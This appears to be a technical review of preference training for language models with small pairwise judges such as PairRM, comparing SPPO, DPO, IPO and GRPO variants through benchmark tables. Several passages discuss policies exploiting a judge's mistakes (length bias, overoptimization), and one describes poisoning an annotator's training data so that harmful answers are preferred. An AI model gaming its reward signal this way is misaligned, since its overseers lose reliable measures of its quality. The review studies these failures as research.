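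Developers also release the last policy rather than the average, and the two behave differently when preferences form a cycle. Suppose the policy writes A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. C's win rate against this mixture is 0.55, A's is 0.50 and B's is 0.45. The update makes C more frequent, which raises B's win rate, and as B becomes more frequent, A's win rate rises in turn. The last policy keeps circling the equal mixture without settling on it. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a different update whose last policy does converge.

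A more basic limit is that the theorem takes the judge's preferences as given. If PairRM ranks a harmful answer above a refusal, the von Neumann winner for its preferences produces the harmful answer. Better convergence brings the policy closer to PairRM's rankings, even where those rankings are wrong.

It is also unclear how much allowing cycles helps in practice. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, reran SPPO with two kinds of judge trained on the same data, one limited to scores and one that can represent cycles. The length-controlled win rate was three to four points lower with the judge that can represent cycles, though the raw win rate was slightly higher. A ranker's cycles may just as easily be errors as faithful copies of human inconsistency.

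### What limits the size of a step

An η of 1,000 sets targets of hundreds of nats. Wu and colleagues do not discuss what this implies, but the policy cannot come close to such targets. A change of +233 nats multiplies an answer's probability by about 10^101. If the policy gives a 300-token answer a typical probability of 60% per token, the answer's log-probability is 300 × ln 0.6, or −153 nats. Making that answer certain would raise its log-probability by only 153 nats.

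The limits therefore come from the optimizer settings. Wu and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 64, and each round was one pass through about 20,000 prompts, or roughly 310 updates. They set the learning-rate schedule for 18 passes, with the first tenth as a warm-up. If the schedule ran as described, the learning rate had risen to only a little over half its peak by the end of the first pass.

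Targets this distant also weaken the anchor that sets SPPO apart from DPO. For the pair of outcomes above, with η = 1,000 and targets of +500 and −500, the loss starts at 500,000. Outcome 1 lowers it to 497,700 and outcome 2 to 497,707. When the target is hundreds of nats away and the policy moves by only a few, the squared loss is almost linear, and with equal and opposite targets it depends almost entirely on the gap, as DPO's does. Unequal targets separate the outcomes, but they favour outcome 1 only if the best answer's win rate is further from one half than the worst answer's.

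In this regime SPPO is close to a policy-gradient method, the standard family in reinforcement learning, because it pushes the probability of each answer up or down in proportion to the answer's win rate minus one half. Wu and colleagues make the same connection and call SPPO a semi-online policy gradient because it collects its samples at the start of each round.

A falling DPO loss is a poor guide to when to stop training. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the win rate can fall at the same time, partly because the policy shifts towards answers outside the training pairs. They recommend choosing the stopping point by win rate. In a loop with one small ranker, a different judge should measure that win rate, or the choice will favour versions of the model that exploit the ranker's mistakes.

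Their experiments also suggest that developers worry too much about the choice of objective. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with many variants of win-rate optimization, changing the KL penalty, the formula and the accuracy of the judge. None of these choices predicted the final win rate, but how far the optimizer lowered the training loss did. Using the evaluation judge as the training signal brought no consistent gain. They recommend running several random seeds.

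### Choosing K, labels and prompts

Comparing more answers gives a better estimate of each one's win rate and a wider spread between best and worst, but the number of comparisons rises quickly. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, twelve times as many as five. The accuracy of the win rates seems to matter less than which answers are selected. Wu and colleagues still picked the best and worst of five answers, but computed their win rates only from the comparison between those two. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was almost the same (28.3% against 28.5%), and the answers were about 9% shorter. This variant saves no ranker calls, since choosing the two answers still takes all ten comparisons.

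**Which pairs to keep.** Pairing the best answer with the worst is common practice. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Qwen2's developers did this with a reward model, and that Llama 3's developers discarded pairs of similar quality. To test the effect of close pairs, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence and trained on the pair closest in quality as well as the pair furthest apart. Translation quality fell, but the policy stayed nearer to the reference model, because the ideal DPO policy leaves the probability ratio between two equally good answers unchanged.

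**Soft or hard labels.** A hard label records only which answer won, so DPO treats a 55% preference like a 99% one. A soft label keeps p, the probability that the preferred answer is better. The formula in Chen and colleagues puts the ideal gap between the two log-ratios at log(p / (1 − p)) / β. With β = 0.1, the gap is 4 nats for a preference of 0.6 and 22 for a preference of 0.9. A hard label amounts to p = 1 and an infinite gap, so only early stopping limits the change. SPPO uses soft labels through the win rate. Soft labels help only if the ranker's probabilities are well calibrated. A ranker that outputs 0.9 for pairs it gets right 60% of the time will produce targets that are far too large.

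**Fresh or reused prompts.** Snorkel and Wu and colleagues both used new prompts in every round, which Wu and colleagues say was to avoid overfitting. Reusing prompts helps when they are scarce and lets the ranker compare new answers to familiar questions, but the policy may memorize answers to those questions. Reusing old answers is worse, because they come from an earlier policy and don't show any faults the current one has developed since.

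### Pairwise judgments in online reinforcement learning

Many developers now sample new answers at every training step instead of once per round. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), has become a standard part of training pipelines along with its variants. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and each receives a reward. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

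advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The update raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for every token in an answer with a negative one. The algorithm clips this update, so once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction since sampling, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the loss. A KL penalty limits the model's total drift from a fixed reference model. SPPO's loss includes neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

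The easiest way to use a pairwise judge here is to make the win rate the reward. In the example with A, B and C, subtracting the average of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.17 gives advantages of +1.37, −0.39 and −0.98. *Range-GRPO* (2026) describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division, so the advantage is the win rate minus one half, the same quantity that SPPO multiplies by η.

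Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences. If three answers have win rates of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, GRPO still gives the best one an advantage of +1.22. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for pointwise judges. As the policy improves, its answers all score between, say, 0.8 and 0.9, the differences are mostly the judge's noise, and dividing by a tiny spread amplifies it. The paper proposes comparing answers instead, because a judge that reads two answers together can still tell them apart. This works only as long as the judge can do so, and a small ranker may lose that ability early.

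Comparing all pairs takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed several shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues first compare each answer with an anchor, the answer the policy writes when it always picks the most likely token, and use the results to seed a knock-out tournament. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) run several knock-out tournaments with random draws and add up the points. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) pick one answer from the group at random and compare the others with it. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) split the group into random pairs, judge each pair in both orders, and discard pairs whose verdict changes with the order. They also give longer winners a smaller reward to counter the judge's bias toward long answers.

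| Scheme | Comparisons for 8 answers, one order | Reward | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | Win rate | Yang and colleagues, as a baseline |
| Three random knock-outs | 21 | Total points, rescaled | Yang and colleagues |
| Anchor, then seeded knock-out | 14 | Final rank | Zhang and colleagues |
| One random opponent | 7 | +1 or −1 | Jia and colleagues |
| Random pairs | 4 | Win or loss | Cao and colleagues |

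These savings matter most with large judges. Yang and colleagues used one with 72 billion parameters, and Jia and colleagues used one with 32 billion. With a ranker the size of PairRM, comparing all pairs takes so little compute that a developer has little reason to accept the extra noise of the methods in the bottom two rows.

Yang and colleagues tested the rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes research reports. After one pass through the data, the model trained on the all-pairs win rate scored 46.3, compared with 42.8 for the best pointwise reward and 32.1 before training. After a second pass, it scored 50.6, and a pointwise method that normalizes each criterion separately scored 50.7. Tournament rewards reached 52.3 after the first pass and 55.1 after the second, but adding a fourth tournament to the best first-pass setting lowered its score to 46.3, so chance may explain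 much of the tournaments' lead. The model that supplied the rewards also graded the reports.

A pairwise reward can also be designed to need little compute. Umer and colleagues used a judge that converts each answer into a list of numbers in one pass, and simple arithmetic on these lists gives the preference for any pair. Eight answers need eight passes through the judge, as with a pointwise model. With a 2-billion-parameter judge, their method reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.1%, compared with 39.9% for GRPO with a score-only judge of the same size. Umer and colleagues credit the gain to how the method splits the judge's preferences into three dimensions and keeps any one from dominating.

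*Pref-GRPO* (2025) isolates the effect of comparison better, though its policy generates images. It used the same pointwise judge throughout but converted the judge's scores into win rates within each group. Training on the raw scores had made the images drift towards a dark style, and training on the win rates greatly reduced the drift. Win rates keep the order of the scores but limit how much an answer gains from an extreme score.

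When rewards are win rates, the average reward in a group is always one half, however good or bad the answers become, so the reward curve cannot show whether the policy is improving. Yang and colleagues used the curve only to check that the reward computation was working, and measured progress on a separate benchmark.

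## What the published training runs gained and lost

The 2024 runs that used PairRM as the only judge greatly improved their models' scores in chat tests. Some also made the model worse at maths, and in one case PairRM gave its highest ranking to the model that GPT-4 rated lowest.

Wu and colleagues copied Snorkel's setup to compare losses under equal conditions. Each of the three rounds used a third of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with five answers per prompt. They ran SPPO, iterative DPO and IPO on Mistral-7B, but only SPPO on Llama-3-8B. IPO is a loss that pushes the gap between the two answers towards a fixed target. For each loss, they kept the settings with the highest PairRM win rate on held-out prompts. They also tested Snorkel's released model.

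The win rates and lengths in the table come from AlpacaEval 2.0. In this test, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, so a 50% win rate means parity. GSM8K consists of school maths problems with known answers, so its scores do not depend on a judge.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length (characters) | GSM8K (%) |
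|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 17.11 | 14.72 | 1,676 | 41.93 |
| Snorkel's DPO, round 3 | 26.39 | 30.22 | 2,736 | 36.77 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81 | 20.44 | 1,723 | 40.33 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23 | 24.46 | 2,028 | 39.95 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30 | 23.39 | 2,189 | 32.30 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78 | 20.77 | 1,693 | 43.75 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.08 | 23.38 | 2,660 | 39.20 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06 | 22.47 | 2,760 | 37.45 |
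| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79 | 23.51 | 1,855 | 43.82 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89 | 27.62 | 2,019 | 44.35 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 | 42.68 |
| Llama-3-8B before training | 22.92 | 22.57 | 1,899 | 75.89 |
| SPPO on Llama-3, round 3 | 38.77 | 39.85 | 2,066 | 74.91 |

(The text of the paper credits IPO with 25.45% and 2,654 characters, but neither figure matches any row of its tables.)

### How large the gains were

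SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 11.4 points on Mistral and 15.9 on Llama-3. More than half of each gain came in the first round. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points for win rates on this benchmark with similar models, so Mistral's 1.6-point gain in the third round could be chance.

Differences in implementation matter almost as much here as the choice of loss. The two DPO runs used the same policy, judge and prompts but ended 4.1 points apart. SPPO leads Wu and colleagues' own DPO run by 6.2 points but Snorkel's by only 2.1.

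All the models wrote longer answers after training. For example, one of Wu and colleagues' sample prompts contains a short passage about the actors who have played Roman Brady, a soap-opera character, and asks who he is. The original Mistral lists the actors and their dates. After three rounds of SPPO, the model goes through the actors twice and adds remarks about the character's romances and business dealings, which the passage does not mention.

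### Where PairRM and GPT-4 disagreed

Wu and colleagues also used PairRM to compare the trained models with one another. For every loss, it ranked each new round's model above the previous one, and it ranked the third IPO model above the third SPPO model. GPT-4 gave that IPO model a length-controlled score of 20.06%, the lowest of the nine models they trained from Mistral, and gave the SPPO model 28.53%. A developer who used PairRM to choose among the three final models would therefore have released the one GPT-4 scored lowest.

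Wu and colleagues attribute the gap between IPO and SPPO to PairRM's bias toward long answers, since the IPO model's answers were 28% longer than the SPPO model's. GPT-4 also favors long answers, but it still preferred SPPO by 8.6 points before the length correction, so the correction did not create the gap. IPO's score on GSM8K, which is graded without a judge model, also fell from 43.75% to 37.45% between the first and third rounds.

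PairRM's input limit may have contributed. It allows 412 tokens per answer, or roughly 1,650 characters of English. If the runs kept that limit, PairRM received only the first three-fifths of an answer of the IPO model's average length, and mistakes after that point did not affect its ranking.

IPO's settings also came from PairRM's win rates, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure the IPO loss caused. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* uses a safer design, checking its small judges against a larger, frozen judge trained on human preferences.

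### Does reranking rule out overoptimization?

Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO did not overoptimize against PairRM, because PairRM could still improve the trained model's output. They had each model write 16 answers per prompt and let PairRM choose one.

| Model | Win rate with one answer (%) | Win rate with best of 16 (%) | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 17.11 | 22.45 | 1,676 to 1,529 |
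| Snorkel's DPO | 26.39 | 29.97 | 2,736 to 2,616 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 32.13 | 2,163 to 2,174 |

(The win rates are length-controlled. Snorkel's earlier leaderboard scores of 34.9 and 30.0 belong to this best-of-16 version.)

The result shows that PairRM could still distinguish better answers from worse ones among the trained model's answers, but it doesn't rule out overoptimization, in which training makes the answers worse overall. For example, if training had padded all 16 candidates with filler, PairRM could still raise the score by picking the most accurate one.

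The test also fails to separate good runs from bad ones. Snorkel's model had lost five points on GSM8K and its answers had grown by 63%, yet it gained as much from reranking as SPPO's did. Reranking the third IPO model, where PairRM and GPT-4 disagreed most, would have been the obvious check, but Wu and colleagues report no such result.

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reran SPPO on Mistral for nine rounds. Performance peaked at 29.17% in the third round and then declined. Tang and colleagues suspect overoptimization, though overfitting is another possibility because the first three rounds use up all 60,000 prompts. Wu and colleagues' original run lasted three rounds, so it stopped at about the right time but could not have revealed the decline.

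On Llama-3, the benchmarks began to diverge within three rounds. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, tested the released SPPO models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The score fell from 31.0 to 30.1 and then 29.8, while the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 31.7% to 38.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a severe collapse, which is too strong, because the score fell by only 1.2 points and stayed well above the 22.3 that Llama-3 scored before training. Meng and colleagues' 95% intervals for Arena-Hard are about two points either way. But the second and third rounds brought no visible gain on Arena-Hard. Wu and colleagues found that Llama-3's average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning did rise slightly over those rounds, from 69.4 to 70.3.

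The evidence against overoptimization is also narrow because GPT-4 did most of the judging, and it compared the models' answers with its own. Wu and colleagues did not have people rate the PairRM-trained models, or measure whether the models refused dangerous requests. The lack of a refusal test is a serious omission because PairRM usually ranks an answer above a refusal. Snorkel AI warns that its model has no moderation mechanisms.

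The published evaluations also didn't measure honesty under pressure, such as keeping to a correct answer when the user objects. The closest test was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. SPPO raised Mistral's score on it from 66.9% to 70.0%, but the test doesn't include a user who objects to the model's answers.

Another group found that SPPO training lowered Mistral's score on EQ-Bench, which asks a model to rate the emotions of characters in a dialogue. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) reports a score of 56.5 after training, compared with 65.9 before. Wu and colleagues had not tested for this decline.

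### Replacing PairRM with a stronger judge

Meng and colleagues directly compared two judges in their work on SimPO, a loss that uses the average log-probability per token and has no reference model. Llama-3-8B and PairRM produced pairs from UltraFeedback prompts, as in the SPPO runs, but training made only a single pass. They later repeated the experiment with ArmoRM, the 8-billion-parameter reward model that beat PairRM by 30 points on RewardBench.

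| Measure | Before training | With PairRM | With ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, length-controlled win rate (%) | 26.0 | 40.3 | 48.2 |
| SimPO, length-controlled win rate (%) | 26.0 | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| DPO, GSM8K (%) | 68.69 | 49.81 | 54.51 |
| SimPO, GSM8K (%) | 68.69 | 50.72 | 55.65 |

With either loss, training on PairRM's judgments improved chat performance about two-thirds as much as training on ArmoRM's. Using ArmoRM, the better judge, instead of PairRM raised scores with all nine losses in the comparison, by 1.0 to 11.2 points. IPO, which had done badly in Wu and colleagues' runs, gained the most. Arena-Hard scores also rose with every loss, though by less.

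These results isolate the effect of the judge fairly well, since the starting policy and the source of the prompts stayed the same. The DPO comparison does this better than the SimPO one, because Meng and colleagues changed two of SimPO's settings along with the judge.

The results do not show which property of the judge mattered, because ArmoRM is 20 times as large as PairRM, scores answers one at a time and was trained on different data. Some of the gain could also come from ArmoRM's preferences being closer to those of GPT-4, which evaluated the results. The policy trained on only one batch of its own answers, so the experiment does not show whether a weak judge's errors build up over several rounds.

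In the project's one check with human voters, Gemma-2-9B rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena after Meng and colleagues trained it with ArmoRM and SimPO. None of the PairRM runs has a comparable result.

### Why maths scores fell

DPO lost 9.6 points on GSM8K, while SPPO gained 0.75 with the same prompts and the same judge, PairRM. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. SPPO's gain is within that margin, and DPO's loss is far outside it. PairRM chose the wrong maths solution two times out of three on RewardBench, which may have contributed to DPO's loss but doesn't seem to explain it alone.

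A better judge doesn't remove the problem. With DPO on Llama-3, the drop was 18.9 points under PairRM and still 14.2 under ArmoRM, which is nearly perfect on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. The learning rate appears to matter more. Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3 with SimPO at three learning rates and tested maths in a different format, which explains the higher starting score:

| Learning rate | Length-controlled win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) |
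|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0 | 78.5 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ raised the chat score by 9.1 points and lowered the maths score by 19.6. Wu and colleagues trained SPPO at a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which may help explain why its maths score held up. Gemma-2-9B kept its maths score at all three rates that Meng and colleagues tried, so the trade-off is not universal. If maths scores fall, a lower learning rate is worth trying before replacing the judge.

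### Runs from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept using PairRM as a judge, and most of the newer work is on making training more robust to its mistakes. Tang and colleagues' RSPO method adds a penalty to the SPPO loss for moving away from the original model as well as the previous round's. The penalty raised Mistral's third-round score from 28.5% to 35.4%, almost as large a gain as DPO got on Llama-3 from switching to ArmoRM. Tang and colleagues tuned the type and strength of the penalty, so some of this gain may come from picking the best of many runs.

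The penalty can also make a model's answers more varied. Tang and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlap. The overlap rose from 0.751 to 0.758 over three rounds of SPPO. With one version of the penalty, it fell from 0.747 to 0.691.

Chen and colleagues address a different weakness. They found that PairRM often gives a large margin to one of two answers that mean nearly the same thing, and SPPO then trains hard on a difference that hardly exists. Their method, S-SPPO, moves the win rate towards one half when the answers are similar:

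adjusted win rate = 1/2 + (1 − similarity) × (win rate − 1/2)

When two answers have a similarity of 0.9, S-SPPO adjusts a win rate of 0.9 down to 0.54. It also encourages the policy to represent the two answers differently. Together, these changes added about two points on each model, and Llama-3's Arena-Hard score no longer declined.

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* changes which answers PairRM compares. In each round, the policy writes one new answer per prompt, and PairRM ranks it against two already in UltraFeedback. Some of the training text therefore comes from other models, so PairRM is not the only outside influence. COPO, the paper's method, also rewards the policy for writing answers unlike its earlier ones. On Llama-3, ordinary DPO on these comparisons raised GSM8K from 76.7% to 80.1% and hardly changed answer length. This is further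 evidence that PairRM alone does not cause the losses seen elsewhere.

The table shows length-controlled win rates for runs with PairRM as the judge.

| Method | Rounds | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 3 | 28.5 | 38.8 |
| S-SPPO | 3 | 30.8 | 41.0 |
| RSPO | 3 | 35.4 | 43.7 |
| DPO with UltraFeedback answers | 3 | not tested | 33.2 |
| COPO | 3 | not tested | 35.5 |
| DPO, Meng and colleagues | 1 | 26.8 | 40.3 |
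| SimPO | 1 | 32.1 | 44.7 |

Small differences between papers' results mean little, because the same model can get different scores. Meng and colleagues measured the untrained Llama-3 at 26.0%, while the other papers use a baseline of 22.9%. When Chen and colleagues scored the released SPPO models with a different version of the GPT-4 judge, the score of the SPPO-trained Llama-3 rose from 38.8% to 44.8% with no further training.

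The single-pass runs raise doubts about whether repeated rounds help. On Mistral, one pass of DPO matched Snorkel's three rounds. Its answers were a third shorter, and its GSM8K score barely changed. Meng and colleagues tuned each method and reported its best result, which gives their runs an advantage. A developer should still try one well-tuned pass first and add rounds only if an independent judge finds an improvement.

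Tang and colleagues also trained Llama-3 with GPM-8B, a preference model with 8 billion parameters. SPPO with GPM-8B did about as well as RSPO with the smaller PairRM, so moving to a larger judge is not always the best next step.

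## Whether a small judge can guide a more capable model

Training on PairRM's judgments raised Mistral's chat scores, although PairRM is far smaller. This may be possible because comparing two finished answers takes less ability than writing either of them. Mistral may also write good answers some of the time already, in which case the labels only have to make those answers more common. Each of these assumptions holds only for some tasks.

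### Which tasks are easier to judge than to do

A small ranker can judge tone, layout and relevance from the wording alone, but facts are harder to judge. A judge needs the same knowledge as the writer to tell which of two drug doses is correct, and a ranker without it can only go by how the answers sound. Maths falls somewhere in between. People find checking a solution easier than producing one because they can work through the steps, but PairRM outputs its verdict in a single pass and has no room to do this.

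Some tasks are easy to check with a program but hard for a judge. *RewardBench 2* includes instructions such as answering without the letter "u", which one line of code can verify. The judge with the best overall score, an 8-billion-parameter model, picked the one compliant answer out of four only 66.3% of the time.

Nearly every chat model can write a refusal, and telling a refusal from a helpful reply takes no expertise. PairRM's low safety scores therefore probably come from its training rather than its size.

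The policy's own ability also limits how much it can learn from a judge. A correctness label is useful only if the policy's five answers to a problem include both a right one and a wrong one. If the policy solves a problem 40% of the time, roughly Mistral's rate on GSM8K, 91% of its sets of five answers will include both. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, only 5% will, so even a perfect judge's labels would rarely be useful.

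Sampling more answers helps only if the judge can identify a correct one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, sampling 50 answers instead of five raises the chance that at least one is correct from 5% to about 40%. But a judge that cannot tell right from wrong will still pick a correct answer only 1% of the time.

### What a judge's labels are worth

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs that differ only in tone and on 52% of pairs that differ only in correctness. The table shows the expected results for 10,000 pairs of each kind.

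| | Tone | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels | 8,000 | 5,200 |
| Wrong labels | 2,000 | 4,800 |
| Right minus wrong | 6,000 | 400 |
| Typical random variation in that balance | 80 | 100 |

If the ranker's errors are random, its wrong labels cancel an equal number of right ones, and the policy learns from the surplus of right labels. For the same number of pairs, this surplus is one-fifteenth as large for correctness as for tone. Relative to the random variation, 10,000 correctness pairs give about as clear a signal as 30 tone pairs. The policy will learn tone long before correctness, although with enough data it could learn both.

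Systematic errors are worse because more data does not average them out. Suppose the judge always chooses the longer answer, and the longer answer happens to be correct in 52% of 10,000 pairs. Correct answers still win 400 more comparisons than they lose, but longer answers now win all 10,000. Doubling the data doubles both margins, so the training signal for length remains 25 times as large as the signal for correctness.

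Errors can also cluster by topic. A judge that is right on 84% of pairs in half the topics and 20% in the other half also averages 52%. Its balance is +3,400 on the topics it handles well and −3,000 on the rest, where training makes the policy worse. Running the ranker again on the same pair cannot help, because its weights are fixed and it returns the same verdict. Scoring each pair in both orders removes only the errors that depend on order.

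### Strong models trained on weak labels

A student does not have to copy all of its teacher's mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. The usual measure in this kind of experiment is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

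If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels would score 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%.

The results were particularly poor for reward modelling, where the student learns to predict which reply people prefer. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports that the student rarely recovers more than 20% of the gap on this task, though the paper may be restating the 2023 results, since it covers the same three kinds of task. Reward modelling is the task in the experiment closest to what a ranker does. The student in that task was a judge, whereas Snorkel's student writes answers, but DPO also trains the policy to reproduce the judge's choices, so the result is a warning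 for Snorkel's loop too.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proposes that a student's gain in accuracy over its teacher is roughly equal to how much the trained student still disagrees with the teacher. For a choice between two answers, this requires most of the disagreements to be corrections. If the student disagrees with the teacher on 10% of pairs and is right in nine-tenths of those cases, its accuracy is 8 points higher than the teacher's. If it is right in only half of them, or if it copies every label, it gains nothing. This suggests stopping training before the policy matches the ranker's choices exactly.

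### A tiny annotator compared with human labels

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, report better results with annotators about the size of PairRM or smaller. They trained a model of 125 or 500 million parameters on 30% of a human-labelled dataset, used it to label the other 70%, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same larger model on the human labels for that 70%.

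Their method, CW-PO, multiplies each pair's loss by the annotator's confidence:

weight = 2 × (sigmoid(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer) − 0.5)

A margin of 3 gives a weight of 0.91, and a margin of 0.1 gives 0.05, so near-ties have little influence. The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the model's answer higher after preference training than before. Training used DPO as the loss, and the figures are averages over three datasets.

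| Annotator | Trained model | Human labels (%) | Annotator's labels, earlier method (%) | Labels weighted by confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million | OPT, 13 billion | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |

The tiny annotators matched or slightly beat people, even though OPT-13B is about a hundred times the size of its annotator. The earlier method also trained its annotators differently, and in a separate test they agreed with people only 55% of the time, compared with 65% for the new ones, so the last two columns do not isolate the effect of the weighting. Discarding uncertain labels is a cleaner test. With the 125-million-parameter annotator, keeping only the 30% most confident labels raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's average score from 66.7% to 70.0%, compared with 65.7% for human labels.

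The comparison with human labels calls for caution. If labels that are right 55% of the time train a model about as well as human labels do, label accuracy may not explain much of the improvement. The labels also determined which answers were used in an earlier round of fine-tuning, so the models in different columns started from different points. Afzali and colleagues compared some of the final models directly, and the confidence-weighted 7-billion-parameter model beat the one trained on human labels on more than half the prompts in each of the four datasets, but they ran each experiment only once.

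Afzali and colleagues also trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as a pairwise ranker in the style of PairRM. This comes close to the clean test of pairwise against pointwise judging that has been missing, since the base model and dataset were the same. The model trained on the ranker's judgments had 7 billion parameters.

| Source of labels | Chat replies (%) | Summaries (%) | Average (%) |
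|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.1 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Pairwise ranker, weighted by confidence | 71.6 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| Pointwise annotator, weighted by confidence | 75.2 | 64.4 | 69.8 |

The pairwise ranker did about as well as people, and the pointwise annotator did better. Afzali and colleagues suggest that the pairwise ranker did worse because its judgments were inconsistent between the two orders and its inputs were longer, which also forced them to discard more training pairs. They took its confidence from only one order, so averaging its confidence across both might have narrowed the gap.

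**Labelling the policy's own answers.** The results above use answers from existing datasets. When Afzali and colleagues had their annotator judge new answers from a 3-billion-parameter policy, as in Snorkel's loop, it did badly.

| Judge, all with about 0.5 billion parameters | Chat replies (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward model | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Their annotator, weighted by confidence | 55.1 | 46.2 |
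| Annotator trained by the earlier method | 56.3 | 44.1 |

On summaries, both annotators left the policy worse than it started. With confidence weighting on existing answers, the same policy had reached 73.3% for chat and 62.7% for summaries. (A separate table gives lower figures, but they match those of the 13-billion-parameter OPT model.) The public reward model is about the same size, so the failure cannot be due to size. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to the difference between the policy's new answers and the older ones they had trained the annotator on. A ranker trained on answers from many models, as PairRM was, may do better.

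They also tested the effect of systematic error by labelling harmful answers as preferred in some of the annotator's training data. As the share of mislabelled examples rose from 5% to 20%, the trained model's harmlessness score fell from 70.1% to 62.2% with the earlier method and from 69.3% to 65.1% with confidence weighting. Weighting roughly halved the drop but cannot eliminate it, because a judge can assign high confidence to a mistake it has learned.

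### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Preference training can improve a model even when both answers in a pair are worse than what it already writes. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) give a simple demonstration in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on answers with different numbers of bold headings.

| Training | Average bold headings per answer |
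|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings in both answers | 6.1 |

Imitation training moved the model towards using three headings. DPO taught it that more headings are better, and it went far beyond anything in the training data, until nearly every word was a heading. A small judge's rankings can therefore train a model to write better answers than the ones ranked, but the model can extrapolate a bias towards headings or length in the same way.

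The method also improved general ability. Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling and, without using a judge, always labelled the larger model's answer as better. Training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on these pairs raised its average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 data, which used answers from much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments, gave an average of 63.0.

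The crude rule agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of pairs. Relabelling the same pairs with GPT-4o gave a score of 62.9, so a better judge brought no overall gain. Even answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 11.4 points below Tülu, raised Tülu's average by 2.1 points when paired with answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

The quality difference within each pair mattered most. Across 21 combinations of Qwen models, results improved as the difference grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Snorkel's loop is less favourable because all the answers come from one model. In a related experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained to favour its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, and its average score rose only from 63.9 to 64.3.

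Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made it worse than before. The probability Tülu assigned to both answers fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

They also analyse a simplified case, in which the student and two teachers each classify points with a straight boundary. Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ measure how well the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher line up with the correct boundary, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. Training can improve the student if:

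(a₁ − a₂) × (1 − a₀²) > a₀ × overlap

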